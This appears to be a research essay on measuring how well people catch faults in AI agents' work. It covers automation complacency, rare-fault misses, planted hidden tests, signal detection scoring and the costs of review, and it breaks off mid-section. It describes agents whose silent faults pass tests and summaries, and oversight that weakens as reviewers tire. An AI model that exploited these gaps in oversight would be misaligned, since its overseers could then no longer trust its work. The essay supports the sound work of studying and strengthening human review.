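People in an experiment on reviewing AI agents can guess that some of the work contains errors. An employee who opens the customer-records run with eleven other runs waiting has no such warning. An experiment can therefore show what people find when they look hard and still be a poor guide to what they will find in their ordinary work.

Expecting errors greatly helps reviewers find them. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who knew the researchers were interested in security found far more of the planted flaws. Being observed and having nothing else to do probably add to the effect.

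Other features of an experiment make people check less. Participants rarely know the company or its customers, they usually get the same reward whatever they miss, and nobody affected by a missed error will call them. Suspicion raises the hit rate and low stakes reduce it, but there is little evidence on how large either effect is when people review agents' work, so researchers can't assume the two cancel out.

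### Lessons from pilots and control rooms

Psychologists began to study this problem when computers took over work from pilots and control-room operators. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. She pointed to older experiments in which even motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Wu and colleagues apply to coding agents her point that people get less practice at catching failures when a system fails less often. If she is right, reviewers may get worse at catching an agent's failures as the agent improves.

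Experimental evidence for the argument in Bainbridge's essay came ten years later, from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). In a simplified flight simulation, participants had to keep the aircraft on course, manage its fuel, and at the same time monitor an automatic system that was supposed to detect and correct engine faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the participant had to notice and step in.

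For some participants, the system handled the same number of faults every ten minutes, either 14 of the 16 or nine. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught roughly a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and roughly 80% when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a further experiment, participants had only the engine system to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

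That last result is a problem for research on AI agents, because most experiments give reviewers a single task, which resembles the condition in which complacency did not appear. The first Magentic-UI study is an exception, since people in it supervised three tasks at once.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system that did none, some, or all of the work. When the system failed and participants had to take over, those who had only been watching it took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves. The watchers had noticed about as much of the information on the screen, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passive watching. Someone who has watched an agent work may similarly remember that it edited `matching.py` without having thought about why the old rule compared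 names.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments that followed. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it. Recruiting experienced developers is therefore not enough to make a study realistic, and researchers also have to give participants other work that competes with the review for their attention.

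### When less checking is sensible

These studies attribute missed failures to divided attention, passive watching and lack of practice. But Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, argued that a person who checks a reliable system less often may be right to do so, and that researchers should call this complacency only when people check less than they ought to.

As a rough example, suppose checking an agent's run takes ten minutes and reveals half of all faults, and each missed fault takes the company five hours to repair. Checking then saves time overall only if more than one run in 15 is faulty. If the agent is wrong in 2% of runs, ten minutes of checking saves an average of three minutes of repair. At that rate, a missed fault would have to take about 17 hours to repair for checking to be worthwhile.

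The calculation depends on accurate inputs. Reviewers may not know the fault rate, and if they rarely check, they will be slow to notice that it has risen. They may also count only their own time, even though Ben Ruiz bears many of the consequences. Still, the calculation means that a drop in checking is not in itself evidence of complacency.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects over seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments they left on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell between January and June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about changes in general.

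The researchers consider reflexive approval the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who began to approve more also commented less. But a person who finds nothing wrong usually has less to write, so better code would produce the same pattern. All the agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which fits a growing backlog but is weak evidence of how long anybody spent reading.

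*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used the same collection to look for signs of declining scrutiny in the wording of reviewers' comments, and got mixed results. Developers' own accounts are mixed too. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, one recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, while others said checking now took more of their time.

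Planted faults could help show whether reviewers become worse at detecting faults over time. If reviewers find 60% of a set of faults in their first month with an agent and 30% of an equally difficult set in their sixth, their detection has declined, regardless of any change in the agent's average quality. Whether the decline is a mistake would still depend on how often the agent errs and how much harm its errors do.

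### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People may also miss faults because they seldom see one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They changed only how often the tools appeared, not how hard they were to see. Psychologists call the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the *low-prevalence effect*. The last column of the table shows how many pictures a person has to search, on average, to come across 20 tools.

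| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Pictures needed for 20 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 40 |
| 10% | 16% | 200 |
| 1% | 30% | 2,000 |

When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on pictures where they hadn't found one. Some of the misses may have been slips by people used to pressing the key for "nothing there". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect of rarity disappeared in their version of the task. In later experiments with more realistic baggage images, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves.

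Reviewing an agent's work takes minutes or hours rather than seconds, so the size of the effect may be different. Pressing the wrong button probably matters less, because few people approve a database merge by accident. Giving up early may matter more, since a reviewer who expects to find nothing can stop after the summary.

Most studies of reviewers have nonetheless used sets of cases in which at least half were faulty, so they may overstate how often reviewers catch faults at work. Suppose reviewers in such a study catch 80% of faulty cases, and a company's agent is wrong in 2% of its runs. The company would then expect its reviewers to miss four of the 20 faulty runs in every 1,000. If reviewers catch only 40% because faults are rare, they will miss 12.

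Researchers use so many faulty cases because a realistic fault rate would require much more reviewing time. At ten minutes per review, getting 20 verdicts on faulty cases takes less than seven hours if half the cases are faulty, but 167 hours if only 2% are.

### Tests hidden in real work

Airports can measure how well screeners detect threats on the job, even though real threats are rare. In *threat image projection*, software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener marks the object, the software displays a message that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss and notifies the screener.

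The method tests screeners amid the noise, queues and tiredness that a laboratory leaves out, but each test takes time while passengers wait. Screeners may learn to recognise images that they have seen before or that don't blend into the bag. The tests also change the job they measure, because they make threats more common and give screeners feedback. That may well keep screeners alert, but an airport can't assume the hit rate would stay the same without the tests.

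A company could do something similar with agents by placing a run with a planted fault in a reviewer's queue. The release software would have to recognise the test and block its release even if the reviewer approves it. The test also has to look real to a reviewer who investigates. A careful reviewer of the customer-records run might search the live database for Ben Ruiz, find his record intact, and realise that the run is a test. To prevent this, the company would have to connect the run to a matching copy of the database. It should also reveal the test as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, so that nobody writes to Ben to apologise for an error that didn't affect his record.

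If 2% of the runs in the queue are tests, someone reviewing ten runs a day will see about one test a week. That is too few to judge an individual within a few months, but a team of 20 would provide about 80 verdicts a month.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tried hidden attention checks with 55 students in a programming lab. Their tool, Clover, suggested single lines of code as the students typed, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. For example, a student who wanted to count upwards might get `count--`, which counts down. A student who accepted such a line failed that check. The researchers did not mention the checks beforehand because a warning would have defeated their purpose, and the university's ethics board approved the deception.

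Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key tended to fail more checks (a correlation of 0.73). Much of this follows from the design, since anyone who accepts every suggestion will fail every check. Comparing how often each student accepted wrong lines and right ones would be more informative, because only a student who can tell them apart will accept wrong lines less often. Failed checks were only weakly correlated with how well students did on the task (−0.17), perhaps partly because a student who accepted a wrong line and corrected it a minute later still failed the check. A test for reviewers should therefore count a fault as missed only if it remains when the reviewer gives final approval.

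An organisation that runs hidden tests can also lose the goodwill of the people it tests. In April 2021, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota. Researchers there had sent the maintainers deliberately flawed patches, without asking permission, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The researchers said they had made sure none of the flawed patches entered the kernel. The maintainers still objected to being experimented on without their agreement, and they spent many hours rechecking the university's earlier contributions.

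### How developers check agents in practice

To make a study realistic, researchers need to know how people ordinarily check an agent's work, but the two most detailed accounts seem to disagree. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 professional developers use a coding agent on 33 real issues in projects they had worked on before. The developers followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their requests. When the agent changed code, they then reviewed the diff 67% of the time and its written explanation 31% of the time. They rejected about one in ten code changes.

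For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, most of them daily. The developers said they rarely watched an agent work. When they did, they mostly glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long.

The different settings could explain much of this disagreement. Kumar's participants were thinking aloud on a video call, usually while controlling a researcher's computer, and most had never used a coding agent before. They worked on one issue at a time, so they had little else to look at while the agent ran. Dhanorkar's participants described their normal work, in which they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People may watch more closely when observed, and they may misremember their habits in an interview. The contrast still suggests that researchers should be careful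 about treating an observed session as a sample of everyday behaviour.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts that developers use when they review an agent's finished work. Some check the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it. Some take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Others skim the output, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd. And when the subject is unfamiliar, developers tend to trust the agent because they can't judge the work. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

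A reviewer using any of the four shortcuts would miss the fault in the customer-records case. The plan was reasonable, the 14 tests passed, the summary looked fine at a glance, and a reviewer who doesn't know the customers would have no reason to doubt the agent. Cases in which only one shortcut fails would show which ones reviewers rely on. One case could have a good plan that the agent didn't follow, and another could have passing tests that never run the faulty code.

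The stakes also affect how closely people check code. One of the developers approved every line of code for a larger system because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. A study that gives reviewers a toy program may therefore lead them to check it only as casually as they think a toy program requires.

#### Approving actions

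Reviewing code and approving an agent's next action are different habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly below the 67% of other developers who did. The share of developers who did this varied somewhat by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and connected services.

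Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show that awareness makes people careless. But they suggest that researchers shouldn't expect warnings about risks to make people approve actions carefully, or assume that people who are careful with code will be careful with actions.

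Approvals therefore need a separate test. In the customer-records case, the agent could ask for permission 30 times, mostly to read files and run harmless queries. The 26th request could be to run the merge script on the live database without a backup. Wu and colleagues suspect that people look less closely as requests accumulate, but they haven't tested this. Researchers could test it by showing the same request third to some reviewers and 26th to others.

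#### Fatigue

Checking an AI's work can also tire people, even when the AI saves them effort overall. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people work on three Python tasks, comparing different ways of using the same language model with using no AI. AI help made the work faster, more accurate and less demanding. The researchers also built an index of how much checking and fixing people had to do, based on signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between windows. This index partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from task to task. However, failed runs and pauses can also indicate a difficult task, so the index doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

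Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described the same problem at work, where the growing number of AI-assisted changes tires reviewers and leads to shallow or skipped reviews. A test that gives a rested person one change to review does not reproduce these conditions.

### Choosing the conditions of a study

No study can fully match working conditions, but researchers can measure how much a particular condition matters by varying it at random. To test the effect of the fault rate, they could have 100 people review two runs a day for two weeks. Half would get ten faulty runs out of 20, and the rest would get only one, the 18th. The 18th run would be the same for both groups, so any difference in how often they catch its fault must be due to the earlier runs or to chance. With 50 verdicts per group, a difference of less than about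 20 percentage points could easily be chance. Researchers should use several faults in that position, matched across the groups, so that the result doesn't depend on a single fault.

In the group that sees few faults, only the first one counts, because a fault puts people on their guard for a while. (In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, that alertness may have faded after a single correct task.)

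*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment that separated a reviewer's belief about the fault rate from the rate itself, though the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the model looked up 7.2 fewer figures per draft. It corrected the error in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a figure that exposed one, so the false rate did harm by reducing how much the model checked. The same design would work with people. If reviewers who expect few faults miss more of them in the same cases, a company should be careful about how it advertises its agent's reliability to its own staff.

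*Session length* should match that of the real job. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the flight simulation, so a ten-minute session may be too short to detect it. Reviewers who speed up during a session may be tired, or they may be improving with practice. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), people read later pieces of code faster without becoming less accurate, which looks more like practice. Researchers can tell the difference by giving the same case early to some reviewers and late to others, then comparing time and accuracy. The same comparison could test the enforced breaks and task rotation that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes to reduce fatigue.

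Reviewers also need other work to finish in the same session, such as answering customers' emails. Researchers should score this work too. Otherwise participants may ignore it, and the study becomes a single-task experiment again.

*Feedback* should arrive as late as it does at work, if it arrives at all. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues repaired far more silent faults after learning how they had done on the first three tasks. Immediate feedback is useful for training reviewers, but a company should measure their performance before the training begins and again some time afterwards.

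The instructions should describe the job without mentioning planted errors. Kumar and colleagues told their participants to concentrate on solving the issue rather than on assessing the AI. For the customer records, the experimenter could tell reviewers that they are responsible for the database this week and have to decide which runs to release. A second group, told to look for errors, would show how many more errors people find when they are looking for them.

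Researchers can make the stakes realistic by paying reviewers for each correct run they release and deducting money for each faulty one. If a missed fault loses a reviewer ten times as much as a correct release earns, people will reject anything doubtful, and both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate will rise. The payments should therefore reflect the consequences of releasing or rejecting a run at work as closely as possible, and researchers should publish them with the results. Researchers can also raise the stakes by telling reviewers that they will have to handle complaints from any customers whose records they fail to protect.

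Obtaining consent is difficult because full disclosure changes behaviour. In a laboratory study, an ethics board may let researchers conceal the planted faults, as one did for Clover, if they explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. In a workplace, employees can agree in advance that some of their reviews over several months will be tests, without knowing which. They will probably be more careful in the first weeks, so the later weeks better reflect normal performance. People are more likely to agree, and less likely to spend their effort on spotting the tests, if managers see only the whole team's results.

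## Scoring accuracy, confidence and uncertainty

A study of reviewers produces verdicts, marks, confidence ratings and times. The obvious score for the verdicts, the percentage that are right, depends heavily on the share of cases that were faulty. If 5% of an agent's runs are faulty, a reviewer who accepts every run without reading it is right 95% of the time.

In the assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers had a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. If 5% of runs were faulty, a reviewer with those rates would catch about half of the faults but judge only 73% of the runs correctly, while a reviewer who accepted every run would judge 95% correctly. If half of the runs were faulty, the first reviewer would judge 61.5% correctly and the second 50%.

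### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more faults by getting better at telling faulty work from correct work, or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory measures this ability and the tendency to reject separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas and point out that the percentage of right answers mixes the two. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate also mixes them.

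The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious the work looks. Faulty work looks more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some correct work looks worse than some faulty work. The reviewer rejects any case that looks more suspicious than a certain threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of faulty and correct work, in standard deviations (a measure of spread). The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between those averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

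```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is `NORMSINV`. For the assertion experiment:

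```
z(0.49) = −0.025        z(0.26) = −0.643
d′ = −0.025 + 0.643       = 0.62
c  = −(−0.025 − 0.643)/2  = 0.33
```

A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell faulty work from correct work, and 0.62 is not much better. A person with a d′ of 0.62 who saw one faulty and one correct assertion side by side would pick out the faulty one about 67% of the time. For comparison, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two simulated alarm systems for a factory in which half of the products were faulty. The system with a d′ of 1.05 was right 70% of the time, and the one with a d′ of 2.6 was right 90%.

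The positive c means that the programmers leaned towards accepting. Without that lean, and with no better eye for errors, they would have rejected 62% of the incorrect assertions and 38% of the correct ones. An instruction to be stricter could therefore raise the hit rate by 13 points without improving anybody's judgement. (The sign depends on which answer counts as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice, so a positive c would mean a lean towards rejecting.)

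Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a trace can shift AI reviewers' criterion for rejecting an answer. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, either without a trace or with traces of increasing detail. They rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations in every condition. But as the trace became more detailed, the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations it rejected, rose from 58% to 96%. A test with only wrong recommendations would have missed this increase and made all five models look nearly perfect.

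The formulas break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens in the last Magentic-UI study, where people with the new interface rejected none of the 24 correct answers. One remedy is to add 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts, and 1 to both the faulty-case and correct-case counts. That gives a d′ of 1.38 for the ordinary trace and 2.15 for the new interface. This large increase comes entirely from two false alarms with the ordinary trace.

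Very low false-alarm rates also make it hard to explain why reviewers catch fewer faults late in a session. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this argument about research on attention. If false alarms rise as detections fall, reviewers have become less sensitive, but if false alarms fall too, reviewers may only have become more reluctant to reject. When there were almost no false alarms at the start, their number can hardly fall, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right. A study of tired reviewers therefore needs some correct cases that look suspicious enough to cause false alarms.

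The measure d′ also assumes that impressions of faulty and correct work follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can test this with graded verdicts, but not with yes-or-no ones. If reviewers rate each case from 1 (surely correct) to 6 (surely faulty), researchers can count every rating of 2 or more as a rejection, then every rating of 3 or more, and so on. This gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, which trace a *receiver operating characteristic* curve. The area under the curve estimates how often a person would pick out the faulty case from a pair, and doesn't require equal spread.

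### What pooled rates hide

The rates of 49% and 26% combine the verdicts of 86 people on 26 functions. The table lists four of the functions separately, which Kaufman and colleagues chose for their follow-up because the results were unusually lopsided or unusually even.

| Function | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 8% | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% | 0.02 | −0.92 |
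| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% | −0.20 | 0.83 |
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% | 1.61 | 0.13 |

People accepted nearly every assertion about `common` and rejected most of those about `match_parens`, and for both functions they could hardly tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. They could tell them apart well for `any_int`. Each rate is rough because it comes from only about 14 verdicts. But the pooled d′ of 0.62 describes none of these functions, and people leaned towards accepting assertions overall even though they rejected most of those about `match_parens`.

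Pooling different people's responses can also make them all look less able than they are. Suppose one reviewer catches 40% of faults with 4% false alarms, and another catches 96% with 60% false alarms. Both have a d′ of 1.5 and differ only in how suspicious they are. Their pooled rates are 68% and 32%, which give a d′ of only 0.94. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore recommend pooling only people with similar sensitivity and bias.

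### The chance that accepted work is faulty

Someone who relies on a reviewer's approval wants to know how likely the approved work is to be faulty. That depends on H, F and the share of all work that is faulty, p:

```
chance that accepted work is faulty
      = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]
```

If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, a reviewer who does as well as the programmers in the assertion experiment would accept about 25 of the faulty runs and 703 of the 950 correct ones. About 3.5% of the accepted runs would then be faulty.

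| Share of all runs that are faulty | Chance that an accepted run is faulty | Chance that a rejected run is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 2% |

In the last row, the review lowers the risk from 1% to 0.7%, and 98% of the rejected runs were fine.

The table uses the same H and F at every fault rate, but they probably vary with it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people searching for rarer targets had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as if they had raised their threshold for reporting one. Suppose c rises from 0.33 to 1 at a fault rate of 1%, while d′ stays at 0.62. The hit rate then falls to 24% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. The chance that an accepted run is faulty rises only from 0.7% to 0.8%, although the reviewer now catches half as many faults. When faults are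 rare, this chance depends mostly on the agent's fault rate, so a low figure isn't evidence of good reviewing.

### Scoring confidence

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers should ask for confidence as a percentage. Ratings on a 5-point scale can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but not how overconfident they are, because 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80%. The table shows 100 verdicts from an invented reviewer.

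| Stated chance of being right | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

This reviewer is well calibrated when unsure but badly overconfident when sure. On average, the reviewer gives each verdict an 82% chance of being right, but 66% of the verdicts are right.

The *Brier score* sums this up in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right verdict and 0.9025 for a wrong one. The reviewer in the table scores 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying "50%" every time.

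A reviewer with the same verdicts who always said "66%" would score 0.224 and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from those answers which verdicts to check again. Studies should therefore publish the table with the score and give the average confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts.

In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were almost as confident in their solution when they had missed the silent fault as when they had repaired it. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when they had repaired the fault and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

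### Partial answers and time

A reviewer can reject faulty work for the wrong reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested whether AI judges could find 553 faults planted in the recorded evidence for research claims. One judge objected that a figure of 10.9 did not match 11.0, but the planted fault was a mismatch between 29.8 and 30.8. The paper therefore reports separately how often a judge found the planted fault, how often its verdict was correct, and how often it raised a false alarm. In a similar check, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their models' hits named the requirement the recommendation violated.

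Studies of people can report both hits made for the right reason and hits made for the wrong reason, but researchers should count both when calculating d′. False alarms have no right reason, so requiring one only for hits would make d′ too low.

Reconstruction scores are easier to interpret after subtracting what people would get anyway:

```
adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)
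```

The reviewer who earned 6 of 12 marks on the customer records has a raw score of 50%, but an adjusted score of only 25% if people who had read only the summary averaged 4 marks. For questions with two options, the baseline from guessing is 50%. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, agent users recognised their own snippets 59% of the time, which gives an adjusted score of 18%, and chatbot users did so 96% of the time, which gives 92%.

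Times need different treatment because a few people take very long. If five reviewers take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 38 minutes, their average is 12 minutes, though four of them took seven or less. Researchers can report the median, here 6 minutes, or analyse the logarithms of the times. Kaufman and colleagues used logarithms, and also dropped 18 of their 737 judgements because they took less than 20 seconds. When a time limit cuts somebody off after five minutes, the right entry is "more than five minutes".

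A short time is good only if the hit rate doesn't fall, so it helps to fix the effort and measure the hit rate. *Counting the Bandages* did this with an AI reviewer by limiting how many figures it could look up in each draft. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points, and the next eight added an average of 8.5 each. Researchers could run the same test on people by giving them two, five or fifteen minutes per case.

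### Why 71 attempts can count as 28

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants repaired 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 51%, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result. But the formula assumes 71 unrelated attempts, and these came from 36 people and only six tasks. People tend to fail a hard task, so after many have failed it, another failure adds little information.

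The *design effect* estimates how much information the repetition costs:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here m is the number of attempts per group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts in the same group. ρ is 0 if attempts in the same group are no more alike than attempts from different groups, and 1 if they always have the same result. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

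Grouping attempts by person makes almost no difference in this experiment. Sixteen people repaired one silent fault and missed the other, close to the 17 expected if a person's two attempts were unrelated. With two attempts per person, ρ is about 0.04 and the design effect is about 1.04.

Differences between tasks matter much more. Successful repairs ranged from 1 of 12 attempts on one task to 9 of 12 on another, which makes ρ about 0.14. With about 12 attempts per task, the design effect is 2.5, so the 71 attempts provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. The interval widens to between 24% and 58%. Even that is optimistic, because six tasks are too few to estimate reliably how much tasks differ. Treating each task's repair rate as a single observation gives an interval from 15% to 64%.

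The 29% to 51% interval is about right for estimating how other people would do on the same six tasks, but only the widest of these intervals is appropriate for estimating how people would do on other tasks with silent faults. Even the widest interval assumes that the six tasks are typical.

Ignoring how results are grouped can also make weak evidence look significant. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review systems by running each three times on eight cases. One system found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a significant difference if all the runs are independent (*p* = 0.017). But repeated runs on a case mostly gave the same result. When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units, *p* rose to 0.0625, and the paper reports no difference between the systems.

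#### Models with person and task effects

Most studies have repeated people and repeated tasks at once, and a statistical model can account for both. A model for d′ looks like this:

```
z(chance of rejecting) = −c + d′ × x + person + task
```

The value of x is +½ for a faulty case and −½ for a correct one. The person term is positive for reviewers who reject more than average, and the task term is positive for tasks that look more suspicious than average. A fuller model also lets d′ differ between people and between tasks. To compare two displays, researchers add one term for the display's effect on c and another for its effect on d′. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for using such models instead of calculating a separate d′ for each person, which is unreliable when each person gives only a few verdicts.

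Kaufman and colleagues included varying effects for people and test items. Dissanayake and colleagues estimated a fixed effect for each of their six tasks and adjusted for repeated attempts by the same person. Fixed effects are sensible with so few tasks, but they limit the conclusions to those six.

### How many reviewers a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new display raises the hit rate from 40% to 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5% significance level. For independent verdicts, the number needed in each group is:

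```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.4)²
  ≈ 95 verdicts on faulty cases
```

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Distinguishing 40% from 50% would take about 385 verdicts per group, four times as many.

The next step is to multiply the number of verdicts by the design effect. If the correlation ρ between one person's verdicts is 0.1 and each person judges ten faulty cases, the design effect is 1.9. Each group then needs 181 verdicts, or 19 people. If each person judges only two faulty cases, the design effect is 1.1, and each group needs 105 verdicts, or 53 people. Longer sessions therefore require fewer people but more reviewing time in total. If the study includes as many correct cases as faulty ones, each person judges twice as many cases, but the number of people stays the same.

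Both groups should judge the same tasks. Differences in difficulty then affect both hit rates alike and largely cancel out. The display may still help with some tasks and not others, and finding that out requires more tasks. Kwon calculated how many cases a comparison of two systems would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. It would need 12 if the better system won on 60% of the cases and never lost, and 25 if it won on 30%. Extra runs on the original eight cases would not have helped.

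### Baselines

Reviewers' scores also need a baseline. For verdicts, d′ already accounts for guessing, since a person who rejects cases at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d′ of 0. Questions about where the fault is need a separate calculation of the chance score. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer with a single lookup chose the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

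Another baseline is *the person without the record*. Some reviewers get the request and the finished work, but no trace, diff or summary. In the customer-records case, they could search the database for families and notice that Ben Ruiz is missing. If 35% of them catch the fault, and 50% of reviewers with the trace do, the trace adds 15 percentage points. *Beyond AI advice* made a similar comparison with a group that received no advice, and divided the change by the largest change possible. Here that would be 15 of a possible 65 points, or 23%.

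The last baseline is *doing the task afresh*, without the agent. The table uses invented numbers to show what a study with all of these comparisons might find.

| Condition | Final work correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent's work unread | 80% | 0 minutes |
| Review and repair without the record | 84% | 9 minutes |
| Review and repair with the record | 88% | 15 minutes |
| Do the task afresh | 90% | 50 minutes |

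With the record, reviewers spend six more minutes and their final work scores four points higher. Their work is nearly as good as work done from scratch and takes less than a third of the time. If doing the task from scratch had taken only 15 minutes, the same reviewers would have saved no time and delivered slightly worse work.

People who do the task from scratch can make the same mistakes as the agent. If a quarter of programmers who write their own matching rule also merge Ana and Ben Ruiz, some reviewers probably miss the fault no matter how readable the trace is, because it doesn't occur to them that relatives might share an email address.

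## Using measured accuracy to decide how much an agent may do

A company that has measured its reviewers' accuracy still has to decide which tasks to give an agent and which of its actions someone must check. The repair rate alone isn't enough to decide this, because a low rate matters little if the agent rarely makes errors or its errors cost little to fix.

### The cost of the faults that remain

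Suppose an agent makes N changes, a share e of them contains a silent fault, and reviewers repair a share q of the faulty ones. If each unrepaired fault costs L hours of work, the expected loss is:

```
loss = N × e × (1 − q) × L
```

In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired 28 of 71 silent faults, a repair rate q of 0.39. If 5% of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers with that repair rate would fix about 20 of the 50 faults and leave about 30. If the agent's fault rate e were halved, about 15 would remain. To get the same result with the original agent, reviewers would have to repair 70% of the faults, and even the advanced programmers in the experiment repaired only 57%. In general, halving e reduces the number of remaining faults as much as raising q halfway from its present value to 1.

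Reviewing also takes time, and reviewers reject some correct work. If each review takes t hours, F is the false-alarm rate, and each needless rejection costs R hours, the full cost is:

```
cost = N × e × (1 − q) × L     unrepaired faults
     + N × t                   review time
     + N × (1 − e) × F × R     needless rejections
```

Suppose a review takes ten minutes, reviewers reject 10% of correct changes, and sorting out each of those rejections takes half an hour. For 1,000 changes, this work takes about 214 hours and leads to 19 or 20 repairs. Reviewing every change saves time overall only if an unrepaired fault wastes more than about 11 hours. L should include the time other people lose to a fault, such as the hours Ben Ruiz spends trying to find his account.

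### When reviewers catch less as the agent improves

These figures hold q fixed, but people may check less closely when faults are rare. The table shows how that could affect two invented teams, one with the repair rate from the Python experiment and one that starts with a much higher rate.

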